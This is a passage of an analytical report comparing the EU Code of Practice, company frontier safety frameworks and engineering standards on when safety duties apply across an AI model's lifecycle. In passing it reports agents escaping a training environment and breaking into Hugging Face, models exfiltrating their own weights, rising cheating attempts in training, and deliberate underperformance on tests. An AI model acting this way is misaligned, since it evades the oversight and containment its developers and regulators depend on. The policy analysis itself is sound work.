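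Between 2037 and 2040, the company would have to protect the model without having to keep the records that explain why it was dangerous. The security duty may end sooner, because the Code exempts a model that is less capable than at least one model with publicly available weights. Over a decade, an open-weight model could easily overtake the company's model, and a thief would then have less reason to steal the company's model.

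If nobody uses the withdrawn model, ending monitoring does little harm, and the main remaining danger is theft. But if the company's engineers are still using it as a coding agent in 2031, with new tools that didn't exist when it was on sale, the model may be more dangerous after post-market monitoring has ended than it was at release.

The company would find it harder to claim that this internal use is out of scope than if it had never sold the model, because a later withdrawal doesn't undo the fact that the model was placed on the market. Since use is part of the lifecycle, the general duty to assess and reduce systemic risks should continue. But withdrawal removes the monitoring that would normally supply evidence for the assessment, so the company would need another way to collect it.

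The rules don't fit a model's return to the market well, because only the first time a provider makes a model available counts as placing it on the market. If the company started selling the model again in 2032, the ten-year record-keeping period would, on a literal reading, still run from 2027. Monitoring should presumably restart, because the model would again have outside users.

The Commission counts copying a model onto a customer's infrastructure as one way of placing it on the market. That customer may keep using the copy for years after the developer withdraws the model from sale. A rule that ends monitoring on the day sales stop would then end it while the customer was still using the model. The same applies to open weights, which nobody can recall.

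## What the EU Code requires at each point in a model's life

The Code's safety and security chapter has one fixed checkpoint, the day a company first places a model on the EU market. Before that day, companies choose when to test. Afterwards, duties recur at set intervals or follow a change in the model, its use or the evidence about it. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out these duties in ten commitments, each with one or more measures. The text dates from July 2025, and the European Commission was still publishing advice on how to interpret it in October 2026.

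### Tests during development

Measure 1.2 requires companies to assess a model's systemic risks continuously. During development, this mainly means running "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated benchmarks, at trigger points the company chooses. The Code suggests defining these points by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, the computing power used to run the model, or the model's affordances (the tools and permissions it has). For example, a company could test after every fourfold increase in training compute and again before it connects the model to the internet. Anthropic's old compute intervals and Microsoft's six-monthly screening would both qualify as trigger points.

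The company must describe and justify its trigger points in its framework. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days of the company's final internal approval, so it can question a plan with only one test, at the end of training. But the Code doesn't set a minimum number of tests or a maximum time between them.

The lighter tests also don't have to meet the Code's quality standards for a full assessment. Under those standards, testers try to draw out everything a relevant attacker could get from the model, and they guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. A quick benchmark run on a half-trained model may do neither, so a low score is weak evidence of safety. The company has to broaden or deepen its assessment in light of the results, up to the full process if necessary, but the Code doesn't specify which results require this.

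Security duties apply during development too. At a minimum, the company must plan for outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. It must also plan for insiders, which here include AI models. The listed measures include running models in isolated environments so that they can't copy their own weights out of the company. Protection can increase in steps as the model becomes more capable.

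### The full assessment and the Model Report

Before placing a model on the market, the company must complete a four-step assessment:

1. **Identify the risks.** Every company must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights, and write scenarios for each risk it finds.
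2. **Analyse them.** The company collects outside evidence, tests the model, works out how the harm could come about, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".
3. **Decide whether they are acceptable.** The company compares the model with risk tiers or other criteria from its own framework. For the four compulsory risks, it must use measurable tiers based on capabilities, with at least one tier above the model's current level.
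4. **Reduce any unacceptable risk.** The company adds safeguards and returns to the first step.

Besides the version on sale, the assessment covers the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any widely used versions.

The decision in the third step must include a safety margin that accounts for later gains in capability, abilities the tests missed, and safeguards that people learn to get around. The Code doesn't set the size of the margin, so a company chooses both its own limit and how far below that limit it must stay, and it must justify both choices to the AI Office. Stein-Perlman found no such margin in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

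Test teams must have enough time to design, run and analyse their evaluations, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, but the company can go ahead without them if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then treat the lack of outside testing as a source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

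In the Model Report, the company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. The report also contains the test results, any available reports from outside evaluators, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These samples let the AI Office check whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or a badly run test.

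The Model Report is due "by the time" the company places the model on the market. There is no waiting period and the company doesn't need the AI Office's approval, so the AI Office could receive the report on the day of release. Release is a gate in the sense used earlier, because the company must first find the risks acceptable, but the company itself makes that judgment.

Commitment 8 divides responsibility for risk into overseeing it, managing it, monitoring how others manage it, and providing assurance that the process works. A company can satisfy the commitment by, among other things, giving the monitoring job to an executive who doesn't also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies this division as the part of the commitment that most needs clarification and offers a detailed checklist.

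### Monitoring, updates and the yearly review

After release, the company must monitor the model for evidence that its risks have become unacceptable. The company can collect user feedback, pay people who find flaws, search forums and known malware for signs of misuse, or analyse usage logs in ways that protect privacy. It must also monitor the model in any of its own products that use it.

The company must also give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code doesn't define "adequate", and the company writes the criteria for selecting evaluators, which it must publish. If a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the evaluators get that text too. The company may not train on their tests without permission, or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. It normally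 can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

The company must update the Model Report when it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. Examples include further post-training, new tools, a serious incident involving a similar model, and better test methods that cast doubt on the old results. If the cause is a deliberate change that the company plans to put on the market, it must first finish a new full assessment and the updated report. Otherwise, it has "a reasonable amount of time".

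Separately, a company must update the reports for its most capable models on the market at least every six months. The company can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed, or if it will release a more capable model in less than a month. OpenAI's public framework is slightly looser, because it lets the company skip the update if capabilities have not *materially* changed.

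The company must review its framework at least every 12 months, starting from when it places a model on the market, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. The review must list each time the company failed to follow the framework and explain why. It could be the most revealing document produced under the Code, but the Code doesn't expressly require the company to send it to the AI Office unasked.

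### A worked timeline

The table shows invented dates for a company new to the Code that trains its first model with systemic risk. Business days are Monday to Friday, including any public holidays.

| Date | What the company does | What the Code or the AI Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | Estimates that training will pass 10²⁵ operations | Notice to the Commission by 18 January |
| 11 January | Notifies the Commission | Confirmed framework by 8 February |
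| 18 January | Starts pretraining | Continuous assessment |
| 8 February | Confirms its framework | AI Office access by 15 February |
| 12 April | Lets staff use an early version | A lighter test, if the framework makes staff access a trigger point |
| 5–30 April | Runs a public call for outside evaluators | An early search |
| 3–28 May | Runs the full set of tests | Enough time, usually at least 20 business days |
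| 15 June | Places the model on the market | Model Report, or an interim report with the full one by 6 July |
| 16 August–10 September | Tests a version with more reinforcement learning | New full assessment |
| 17 September | Confirms the updated Model Report | AI Office access by 24 September |
| 20 September | Makes the new version available | Assessment and updated report already complete |
| 4 October | Learns that the model took part in a serious cyberattack on a university | First incident report by 9 October |
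| 15 November | Resolves the incident | Final incident report by 14 January 2028 |
| 24 March 2028 | Still sells the model as one of its most capable | Another updated Model Report, unless an exception applies |
| 15 June 2028 | Reaches one year on the market | Review of the framework |

The company confirms its framework three weeks after it starts pretraining. During those weeks it has a general duty to assess risk but need not have set any trigger points. The gap is short compared with a training run of several months, and it shouldn't recur, because the framework will already exist when the company trains its next model.

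The framework has a second deadline, two weeks before the model is placed on the market. Here that is 1 June, which is after the first deadline, so it has no effect. The second deadline is the earlier one only when a company notifies the Commission less than six weeks before release.

The delay available in June is more significant. A company may submit the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company supplies an interim report without delay. The interim report must give the reasons for accepting the risk and describe any material changes in the wider risk landscape, but it doesn't have to include the test results. In this example, the public could use the model for three weeks before the AI Office saw the evidence behind the decision.

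The AI Office can also receive the report on the September update after its release. The company must finish its assessment before 20 September, but it has until 24 September to submit the updated report. The wording seems to allow the delay of 15 business days for updates as well, which would move the deadline to 15 October, 25 days after customers got the new version. The rule ensures that the company assesses the change before releasing it, but doesn't give the AI Office a chance to object first.

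Incident reports have shorter deadlines, counted in calendar days from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The last column uses an assumed start date of 4 October.

| What the model's involvement led to | Time for the first report | Due date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 6 October |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days | 9 October |
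| A death | 10 days | 14 October |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | 19 October |

A reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and how the company is responding. If the company files it on 9 October, it must file an intermediate report by 6 November, because the incident is still unresolved after four weeks. The final report, due within 60 days of resolution, adds an analysis of the causes. The October attack might also undermine the company's case for accepting the risk. The company would then have to update the Model Report and perhaps review its framework earlier than planned.

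The Code doesn't require a separate report on a near miss, a situation that could have become a serious incident but didn't. On 26 and 27 June 2026, OpenAI's agents had taken control of a shared service but had not yet broken into Hugging Face. If the Code had applied to that model, OpenAI could probably have treated the June alert as a near miss. The alert might have been a reason to reassess the model, but OpenAI would not have had to tell the AI Office about it until the harm occurred.

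### Whether risky training may continue

Measure 4.2 allows a company to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. This condition applies to development, but the Code sets no date during a model's first training run by which the company has to make the determination. The company makes it in the third step of the full assessment, which Measure 1.2 makes compulsory only before the company places the model on the market and when a Model Report needs an update, and a model in its first training run has no Model Report yet.

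On a strict reading, a company may not develop a model until it has found the risk acceptable. Before pretraining there is no model to test, so the company would have to rely on forecasts and on similar models. This is possible, and Meta already forecasts the risks of its planned models. But if every company needed a full determination before it started training, there would be little reason for the Code to make placing on the market the deadline for the assessment.

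On a lenient reading, Measure 4.2 would restrain a company only after it had found a risk unacceptable. The company could then keep training by putting off its decision about the risk. This incentive to avoid assessing risks would defeat the purpose of continuous assessment.

The better reading lies between these two. Measure 4.2 also covers risks that a company can reasonably foresee will soon be unacceptable, and Measure 1.2 requires a deeper assessment when the lighter tests indicate a need for one. A company with a worrying result therefore can't wait until release to decide whether to proceed. The Model Report must also describe how the company decided to proceed with development, so the company is evidently expected to make such a decision. The Code's recital on interpretation supports this reading, because under it companies should interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing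 and reducing systemic risk.

In the worked example, suppose a lighter test on 8 March shows the model is close to the next tier for cyberattacks, and the company expects it to get there by April. On the middle reading, the company must, before training further, make sure its safeguards will keep the risk acceptable. On the lenient reading, it could keep training for another eight weeks, until the full tests begin on 3 May, and let staff use the model in the meantime.

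Even the middle reading leaves a company a lot of freedom. The company chooses the trigger points and sets the tiers, and its lighter tests may miss the capability. The steps in Measure 4.2 also mostly concern the model's availability on the market. If a risk is unacceptable, the company must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risk again. The list doesn't mention suspending a training run, though a company that must act "prior to proceeding" would presumably have to stop in the meantime.

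### The exemption for similarly safe models

Some duties do not apply when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already dealt with. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model might qualify. For each risk, the company compares the new model with a safe reference model. It must foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen and know of nothing else that would materially increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences.

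The reference model is normally one that has gone through the full assessment and whose Model Report has already gone to the AI Office. The company must also know the model in detail and have access to its weights, so a competitor's closed model wouldn't normally qualify.

| Duty | If the model qualifies |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators' tests before release | Not required for that risk |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Not required for that risk |
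| Six-monthly update of the Model Report | Not required, if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Public summary of the Model Report | Not required |
| Full assessment and the company's own tests | Still required, though the company can reuse earlier work that remains appropriate |
| Model Report, including the case for the exemption | Still required |
| Incident reports | Still required |

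The exemption therefore mostly removes outside scrutiny. This is reasonable if the new model is weaker, since evaluators have limited time and should spend it on the most dangerous models. But outside evaluators are often the people best placed to notice that a comparison is wrong. The test also depends partly on known differences between the models, and a company that investigates less will find fewer of them.

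Small increases could also add up. Suppose a company considers a gain of one point on a 100-point benchmark too small to matter. If each model scores one point more than the previous one and serves as the reference for the next, the eleventh model would score ten points more than the first, and outside evaluators might not have tested any model after the first. The Code offers some protection, because every model still needs a full internal assessment and the comparison must include a wide enough safety margin for uncertainty. A simple remedy would be to compare each new model with the last one that outside evaluators tested.

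A model placed on the market before the Code's publication can also serve as a reference without a full assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. This provision matters less every year because new frontier models usually outscore those from early 2025.

If a reference model turns out to be dangerous, the company has six months to find another reference model or carry out the duties it skipped. The newer model can stay on the market in the meantime, unless the discovery also undermines the company's reasons for accepting that model's risk.

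### How enforcement began

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office relied on technical discussions before its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and these discussions would continue or even intensify afterwards. A separate law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the AI Act's main rules for high-risk AI systems but, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), did not change the August date for general-purpose models.

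Since then, besides imposing fines, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats the power to demand information as the basis for the others, because the AI Office can't judge compliance without information. A company that doesn't answer, or gives an incomplete or misleading answer, can be fined for that alone. If the information isn't enough, the AI Office can examine the model directly, including its source code. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* covers the detailed procedure, which took effect on 10 August.

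Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can evaluate models before release. This could partly make up for the late arrival of the Model Report, since the AI Office learns which models are coming from the notice a company sends when it expects to pass the compute threshold. Missing one of the Code's deadlines doesn't automatically lead to a fine, because the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act.

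The first formal requests, sent on 24 August, were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, and providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

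Virkkunen didn't name the companies that received the safety questions. Some providers received none, because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Apart from the question on theft, the topics she listed mainly concern outside scrutiny and the period after release. They don't include the trigger points or the decision to continue training, where the Code is least clear.

The summer's incidents led the Commission to send further, more specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, which Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported on the 12th. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also wants information on reports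 that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied, but little else is known about their answers. Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a Commission spokesperson who said the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc also cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or in January. The Commission had not announced any by 6 December.

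In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, signatories including The Future Society and the AI researcher Stuart Russell ask the Commission to use all its powers if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. They say the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The Code already gives the AI Office samples from each test, but a company could still submit accurate samples from a test it ran badly or too late.

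Formal proceedings would also raise the question of when the Act's duties begin. The break-ins happened during tests, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), lawyers dispute that it does. But Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the Act's exemption for research. If the Commission adopts that argument and the courts accept it, companies will find it much harder to treat assessment during development as optional. Otherwise, compliance with the Code's duties before release may be largely voluntary.

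## The texts compared stage by stage

The table compares the versions current in early December 2026. These are Anthropic's version 3.4, Google DeepMind's version 3.1, Meta's version 2, Microsoft's framework of February 2026, both of OpenAI's frameworks, and the safety and security chapter of the EU Code. Where OpenAI's two texts differ, the cell shows the stronger mark.

- G is a binding gate. Anyone who follows the text may not start or continue the stage without meeting a stated condition.
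- G* is a gate with no fixed test behind it. The company must stop if it knows of a dangerous result, but nothing obliges it to look for one at that stage.
- A is a required assessment. Someone must test or analyse the model or system at that stage, but no result automatically stops the work.
- M is a mention. The text names the stage, recommends a step there, or imposes some other duty, such as describing the data.
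- A dash means none of these.

"Binding" here means binding under the text's own terms, since companies can rewrite their frameworks. A gate that depends on what competitors do counts as M. So does advice that a reader is free to ignore, which is why no entry in the NIST column is higher than M. In the first two rows, A requires work on a particular planned system or model, so an analysis that covers all of a company's models at once counts as M.

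| Stage | IEC 61508 | ISO/IEC 5338 | NIST AI RMF | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | Microsoft | OpenAI | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept and scope | A | M | M | – | – | A | – | – | M |
| Hazard analysis and safety requirements | A | A | M | M | M | A | M | M | M |
| Data | M | A | M | M | M | – | – | – | M |
| Pretraining | G | M | M | M | G* | G | G | G* | G* |
| Post-training | G | M | M | M | G* | G | G | G* | G* |
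| Validation | A | A | M | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| Internal deployment | – | – | – | A | G* | A | M | G | G* |
| Release | G | M | M | A | G | G | G | G | G |
| Operation and monitoring | A | A | M | A | A | A | A | A | G |
| Modification | G | M | M | A | G | A | A | G | G |
| Retirement | A | M | M | – | – | – | – | – | M |

IEC 61508 has one building phase, so its two training cells in the table record the same gate, which is that the safety requirements must be complete before anyone designs the safety system. Its release cell records the rule that validation comes before operation. ISO/IEC 5338 gets an A for data because a team can hardly label and prepare data without examining them.

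Other cells could reasonably be marked differently. Meta's framework leaves unclear whether executives must approve internal use; if they must, that cell should be a G. On the most lenient reading of Measure 4.2, the Code has no gate on training until a company has found a risk unacceptable. The dashes are the least certain marks, since a passing phrase is easy to miss in a long text.

### Gates on training without a test

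Pretraining, post-training and release have six gates each, but three of the six on each training stage are weaker and have an asterisk. Google, OpenAI and signatories of the Code would have to stop or add protection if they knew that a model in training had become dangerous enough, but none of them has to test for this at a fixed point in a first training run.

Microsoft has to screen models during and after pretraining, and Meta has to track each model against comparable ones throughout development. Both companies are therefore more likely to apply their gates in time, although Microsoft's screening measures general abilities and could miss a dangerous ability.

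The conditions on training differ too. At Google, and for High models at OpenAI, the only condition is how well the company protects the weights. This is a weak safeguard to rely on so heavily. In November 2025, the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cited a study of earlier voluntary promises, which found that AI companies showed the least commitment to securing model weights and the most to measures such as watermarking. Protecting weights from theft also does little to control what a model does during training. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents reached the internet while the model was still in training, and the danger came from their own actions.

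### Five kinds of trigger

The texts use five main kinds of trigger to decide when an assessment is due.

A compute trigger depends on how much compute training has used. Microsoft's rule, for example, applies to fine-tuning that takes more than a third of the compute used in the original training. An elapsed-time trigger depends on how much time has passed, as with Anthropic's interval of three to six months between Risk Reports.

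Capability triggers depend on a test result, and METR quotes two from smaller developers. G42, an Emirati company, runs preliminary benchmarks and presumes a model is safe if it scores below an outside model already shown to be under the danger threshold. Magic, which builds coding models, brings in its full set of dangerous-capability tests once a model exceeds 50% on a programming benchmark at the end of a training run.

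A change of access means new users, new tools or new permissions, such as when OpenAI lets customers fine-tune a model. Incident triggers apply after something has gone wrong, which under the Code includes near misses and incidents involving another company's similar model.

An invented example shows what each kind can miss. A company fully tests a model on 1 January 2027 and releases it that day. Training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The company has only one of these rules for testing again:

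- **Compute:** total training compute has quadrupled.
- **Time:** six months have passed.
- **Capability:** the score on a general benchmark, which staff run after each training run, has risen by at least five points.
- **Access:** the model is about to get new users or tools.
- **Incident:** someone has used the model to cause serious harm.

| Date | Event | Rule that makes a test due at once |
|---|---|---|
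| 15 February | A reinforcement learning run of 6 × 10²³ operations raises success on hacking tasks from 20% to 60%, and the general score by six points | Capability |
| 1 March | Engineers connect the model to the company's own servers | Access |
| 10 April | Outsiders publish a tool that makes the same model much better at finding software flaws | None |
| 20 May | A criminal gets around the safeguards and uses the model to break into a hospital | Incident |
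| 10 June | More pretraining brings the total to 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, but the general score rises only two points because it was already near the maximum | Compute |

The February run used 2% of the original compute. Under the compute rule, the company could do 150 runs of that size before a test fell due:

(4 − 1) / 0.02 = 150

Anthropic's old effective-compute rule was meant to avoid this problem, but the company could not measure what post-training added.

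The time rule would eventually lead to a test after every one of these events, on 1 July. By then the improved hacker would have been in use for 136 days, and the hospital break-in would be six weeks old. How much a model can change between two dates also depends on the pace of progress. At the 35-fold yearly growth in effective compute that Anthropic estimated for 2018 to 2024, six months allows roughly a sixfold increase:

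√35 ≈ 5.9

That is more than the fourfold increase that once triggered a test at Anthropic. If progress were twice as fast, the same six months would allow a 35-fold increase.

The capability rule catches the February jump only because the general score happened to rise with the hacking score. It misses the April tool because staff run the benchmark only after training, and it misses the June run because the benchmark has become too easy. Microsoft replaces benchmarks once the best models score above 70%, which reduces the problem of easy benchmarks but would not help the rule catch the April tool.

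A capability rule can also miss a change in what a model tends to do. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat had become more common during a training run that contributed to the Hugging Face model, and a test of ability alone might not have detected this. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre proposes a "dual-trigger" approach that combines capability triggers with safety benchmarks, which it says are still in development.

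Microsoft also tests when a training run ends, regardless of the run's size, and Google does the same for later versions of a model. This rule would have caught the February and June changes if the test measured the right ability, but it would not have caught the other three events.

The Code can cover all five events through its grounds for updating a Model Report, which Samwald and colleagues extend to changes in use and increases in the computing power used to run the model. But apart from the six-monthly update, which has its own exceptions, each update depends on the company's judgement that its case for accepting the risk has weakened. A company that wants to be sure of noticing all five events needs several kinds of trigger, written into its framework as fixed rules.

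### What the standards have and the policies mostly lack

The table of contents of ISO/IEC 5338 on the website of DIN, the German standards body, lists knowledge acquisition and data engineering after requirements and design. A team that works in this order knows what the system should and shouldn't do before choosing the data.

The texts mention training data only briefly, and none requires anyone to approve a dataset before a model is trained on it. The Code gives data filtering as one example of a safety measure and checking for poisoned data as one way to gather information. Google DeepMind says that its stronger security level may include a review of training data for signs of tampering. Anthropic plans to have AI search its development logs for, among other things, data that conflicts with the constitution describing how Claude should behave. Signatories of the Code must describe the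 training data in the Model Report, but the report isn't due until release.

A single approval at the start would not work well, because data collection can continue until a few weeks before release, as it did for GPT-6 Astra. A process that runs alongside training, as in ISO/IEC 5338, would work better.

IEC 61508 also has engineers plan validation before they build. The first edition's contents list validation planning, then installation and commissioning planning, directly before realisation, the building phase. That order makes it harder to choose a pass mark to suit the results.

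None of the five larger developers has to write a validation plan for a particular model before training it, though some policies include parts of one. OpenAI sets indicative scores in advance, and Meta has its 75% threshold for hacking puzzles. Under the Code, a company's framework must describe the safeguards it would need at each risk tier. Magic goes further in one respect by promising to halt development if a model passes the benchmark threshold before the dangerous-capability tests are ready.

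Anthropic tried something closer to the IEC approach but dropped its prespecified tests in 2024. It said that such tests might miss emerging risks or prove too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. This is a real difficulty, and a greater one for AI models than for pressure vessels. Even so, a company could leave the choice of tests open and still decide beforehand who will judge the results and how much remaining risk it will accept.

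The policies contain even less about installation and commissioning. In their account of IEC 61508, Kazeminia, Junglas and Söffker group these steps with safety validation, separately from design, because a sound device can still fail if someone installs it badly. For an AI model, the equivalent would be checking that every route to the model passes through the filter and that the monitor is receiving data. The frameworks instead address how well safeguards resist attack.

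Anthropic disclosed in August that one of its misuse filters had a gap that nobody noticed for eleven months. A check of the installed system might have found it, depending on how the gap arose. OpenAI's new safeguards for long-running models covered internal use in July, but its research teams were running other models without them. Strong test results for those safeguards would not have applied to the models they didn't cover.

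The problem grows when another company builds the model into its own product. Under the Code, developers should take foreseeable software and system design into account, but the Code covers models, not finished systems, so the developer doesn't have to check the customer's installation. ISO/IEC 5338 suits this division of work better because its processes are meant for organisations that acquire AI systems as well as those that develop them (ISO, 2023).

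### What the policies have and the standards lack

Some AI policies require tests before a model is finished, while the standards concentrate on the completed system. The main reason is probably that a model in training can already act if its developer gives it tools, whereas an unfinished pressure vessel can't explode because it isn't yet under pressure. Microsoft screens models during pretraining, and METR quotes Amazon's policy of evaluating frontier models "during training and prior to deployment". NIST also recommends testing throughout the lifecycle, but doesn't specify a date or a milestone.

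The three dashes for internal deployment don't all mean the same thing. A plant's own staff normally operate its pressure vessel, so IEC 61508 covers internal use under operation, after validation. ISO/IEC 5338 and NIST don't provide that protection. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each have at least one duty that expressly concerns internal use. The Code's condition also covers a developer's own use, where the law applies.

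The policies also respond when a model becomes more capable while its purpose stays the same. Standards for ordinary AI systems focus mostly on declining performance. ISO/IEC describes planned maintenance and retraining as ways to manage drift and "performance decay". A fraud detector needs attention if it gets worse at finding fraud, but usually not if it improves. Improvement in a frontier model can be hazardous. If a chatbot became much better at programming, its purpose would be unchanged, and an ordinary performance check would count the improvement as a success.

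IEC 61508 falls somewhere in between. Its rules for modification fit less well when unchanged equipment turns out to be capable of more than its designers thought, as with the April tool in the example. Microsoft's six-monthly screening and the Code's provision for better test methods are both attempts to deal with that case.

### Published comparisons

The most widely used comparison is METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR read twelve policies, looked for nine elements in each, and quoted the relevant passages beside the matching measures of the Code. All twelve policies had deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. All except Naver's covered the security of model weights, and nine had capability thresholds.

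Combining METR's lists shows that only six of the twelve policies had all three things a working gate on training needs: provisions on when to test, an effort to bring out the model's full abilities in tests, and conditions for halting development. The six were those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Naver and Amazon had provisions on when to test but no conditions for halting development, while NVIDIA had the conditions but not the provisions on when to test.

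Even a count of six may be too high, because METR recorded whether an element was present, not how strong it was. METR counted NVIDIA as covering halting development based on a passage about "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", which doesn't specify when a pause would be necessary. It counted OpenAI as covering the timing of tests even though version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had dropped its fixed intervals.

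The counts are also out of date. In November 2026, METR's page still carried the December 2025 edition, but Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft had replaced their frameworks by then. Under the rules for the table above, Anthropic's policy would no longer count as having a gate on development.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses a more demanding method, scoring twelve developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The rationale is that the public may expect AI companies to offer assurance similar to that of other high-risk industries. Unlike METR's tally, this method can count a firm commitment for more than a vague one, but the result depends on the weights. Neither comparison focuses on when in a model's life each duty applies.

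The *International AI Safety Report 2025* update looks at the frameworks' content more than their timing. It finds that they vary in scope and detail, and in many cases do not explicitly link a capability to its possible real-world effects. This missing link weakens every later stage, because a company that hasn't worked out how a capability could lead to harm can't easily tell which test result should make it stop.

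METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document, comes closest to connecting company practice with the Code. METR wrote it from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer, drawing mainly on the Code and less on elements common to existing policies. The example suggests that one document could serve as both a company's safety policy and the framework the Code requires. METR warns that it may not fully meet the Code, and it isn't evidence that any real company does.

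### Whether a lifecycle is a fair yardstick

A company could object that its framework was never meant to describe a lifecycle. Risk management, as NIST presents it, is a set of continuing tasks, and a framework for severe risks is only one part of how a company builds models. Anthropic says it wants its policy to focus on the most important measures against catastrophic risk, not to be comprehensive. Google DeepMind describes its framework as a complement to Google's other safety practices. On this view, a dash for data is not evidence about a company's data work.

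The objection is right that the marks shouldn't be added up to rank the companies. The columns have different purposes, and even IEC 61508 has a dash where it needs no separate stage. That standard also allows other lifecycles, as exida notes, so a different order or number of stages isn't a fault in itself.

It is a much less convincing reason not to ask about timing, because the texts themselves contain claims about the lifecycle. Google DeepMind says that its approach lets it monitor a model's capabilities "throughout the entire lifecycle", and the Code repeatedly uses almost the same words. It is therefore fair to check which stages come with a duty. Risk management also depends on timing. A company can have a sound method for assessing a model's hacking ability and still use it too late, after the model has spent weeks in training with access to tools.

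Other company documents may fill some of the gaps, and probably do for data. But outsiders can't hold a company to a practice it hasn't published. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so a duty that appears only in an internal manual may have no legal force under that law.

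## Duties before training and at retirement

The policies impose the fewest duties before training and at retirement. Of the five large developers, only Meta must analyse the hazards of a specific planned model before training it, and none has a duty that expressly applies when it retires a model. By contrast, the functional safety standard IEC 61508 devotes its first five phases to hazards and safety requirements and its last phase to decommissioning.

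### What engineers gain from an early start

Lundteigen compares the reliability required of a safety system to the weight of snow a roof must bear. The weight depends on where in Norway the house will stand, and it affects the walls, the structure and the choice of materials. A builder who learned the weight only after finishing the house might have to replace much more than the roof.

Some AI safeguards are hard to add late. A company can add an output filter to a model shortly before release, but it is much harder to remove dangerous knowledge once the model has learned it, or to isolate a computing cluster after agents have reached the internet from it.

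Some evidence from industry suggests that early mistakes matter most. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) analysed 34 incidents in which control systems had failed. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, the primary cause was inadequate specification in 44% of them, poor design or implementation in 15%, changes after commissioning in 20%, operation and maintenance in 15%, and installation and commissioning in 6%. Testing a system against its specification can't reveal requirements missing from that specification.

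The sample is small and old. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) kept the analysis from its 1995 edition unchanged, although HSE considered the findings still valid. The figures cover only failures, so they can't show how often a good specification prevented one. Early specifications can be wrong, as these failures show, so IEC 61508 requires engineers to keep the safety requirements up to date through every later phase.

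### Forecasts and plans in the Code

The EU Code has no hazard analysis before training, but for each risk with tiers, it requires a company to estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate may draw on forecasts made jointly with other developers.

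In the yearly review of its framework, a company must also consider how it expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. In each Model Report, it must outline how it intends to develop the model further over the next six months, how later and more advanced models may differ, and which new safeguards it plans for them. The report on one model can therefore give the AI Office early notice of the next model, perhaps before its training begins.

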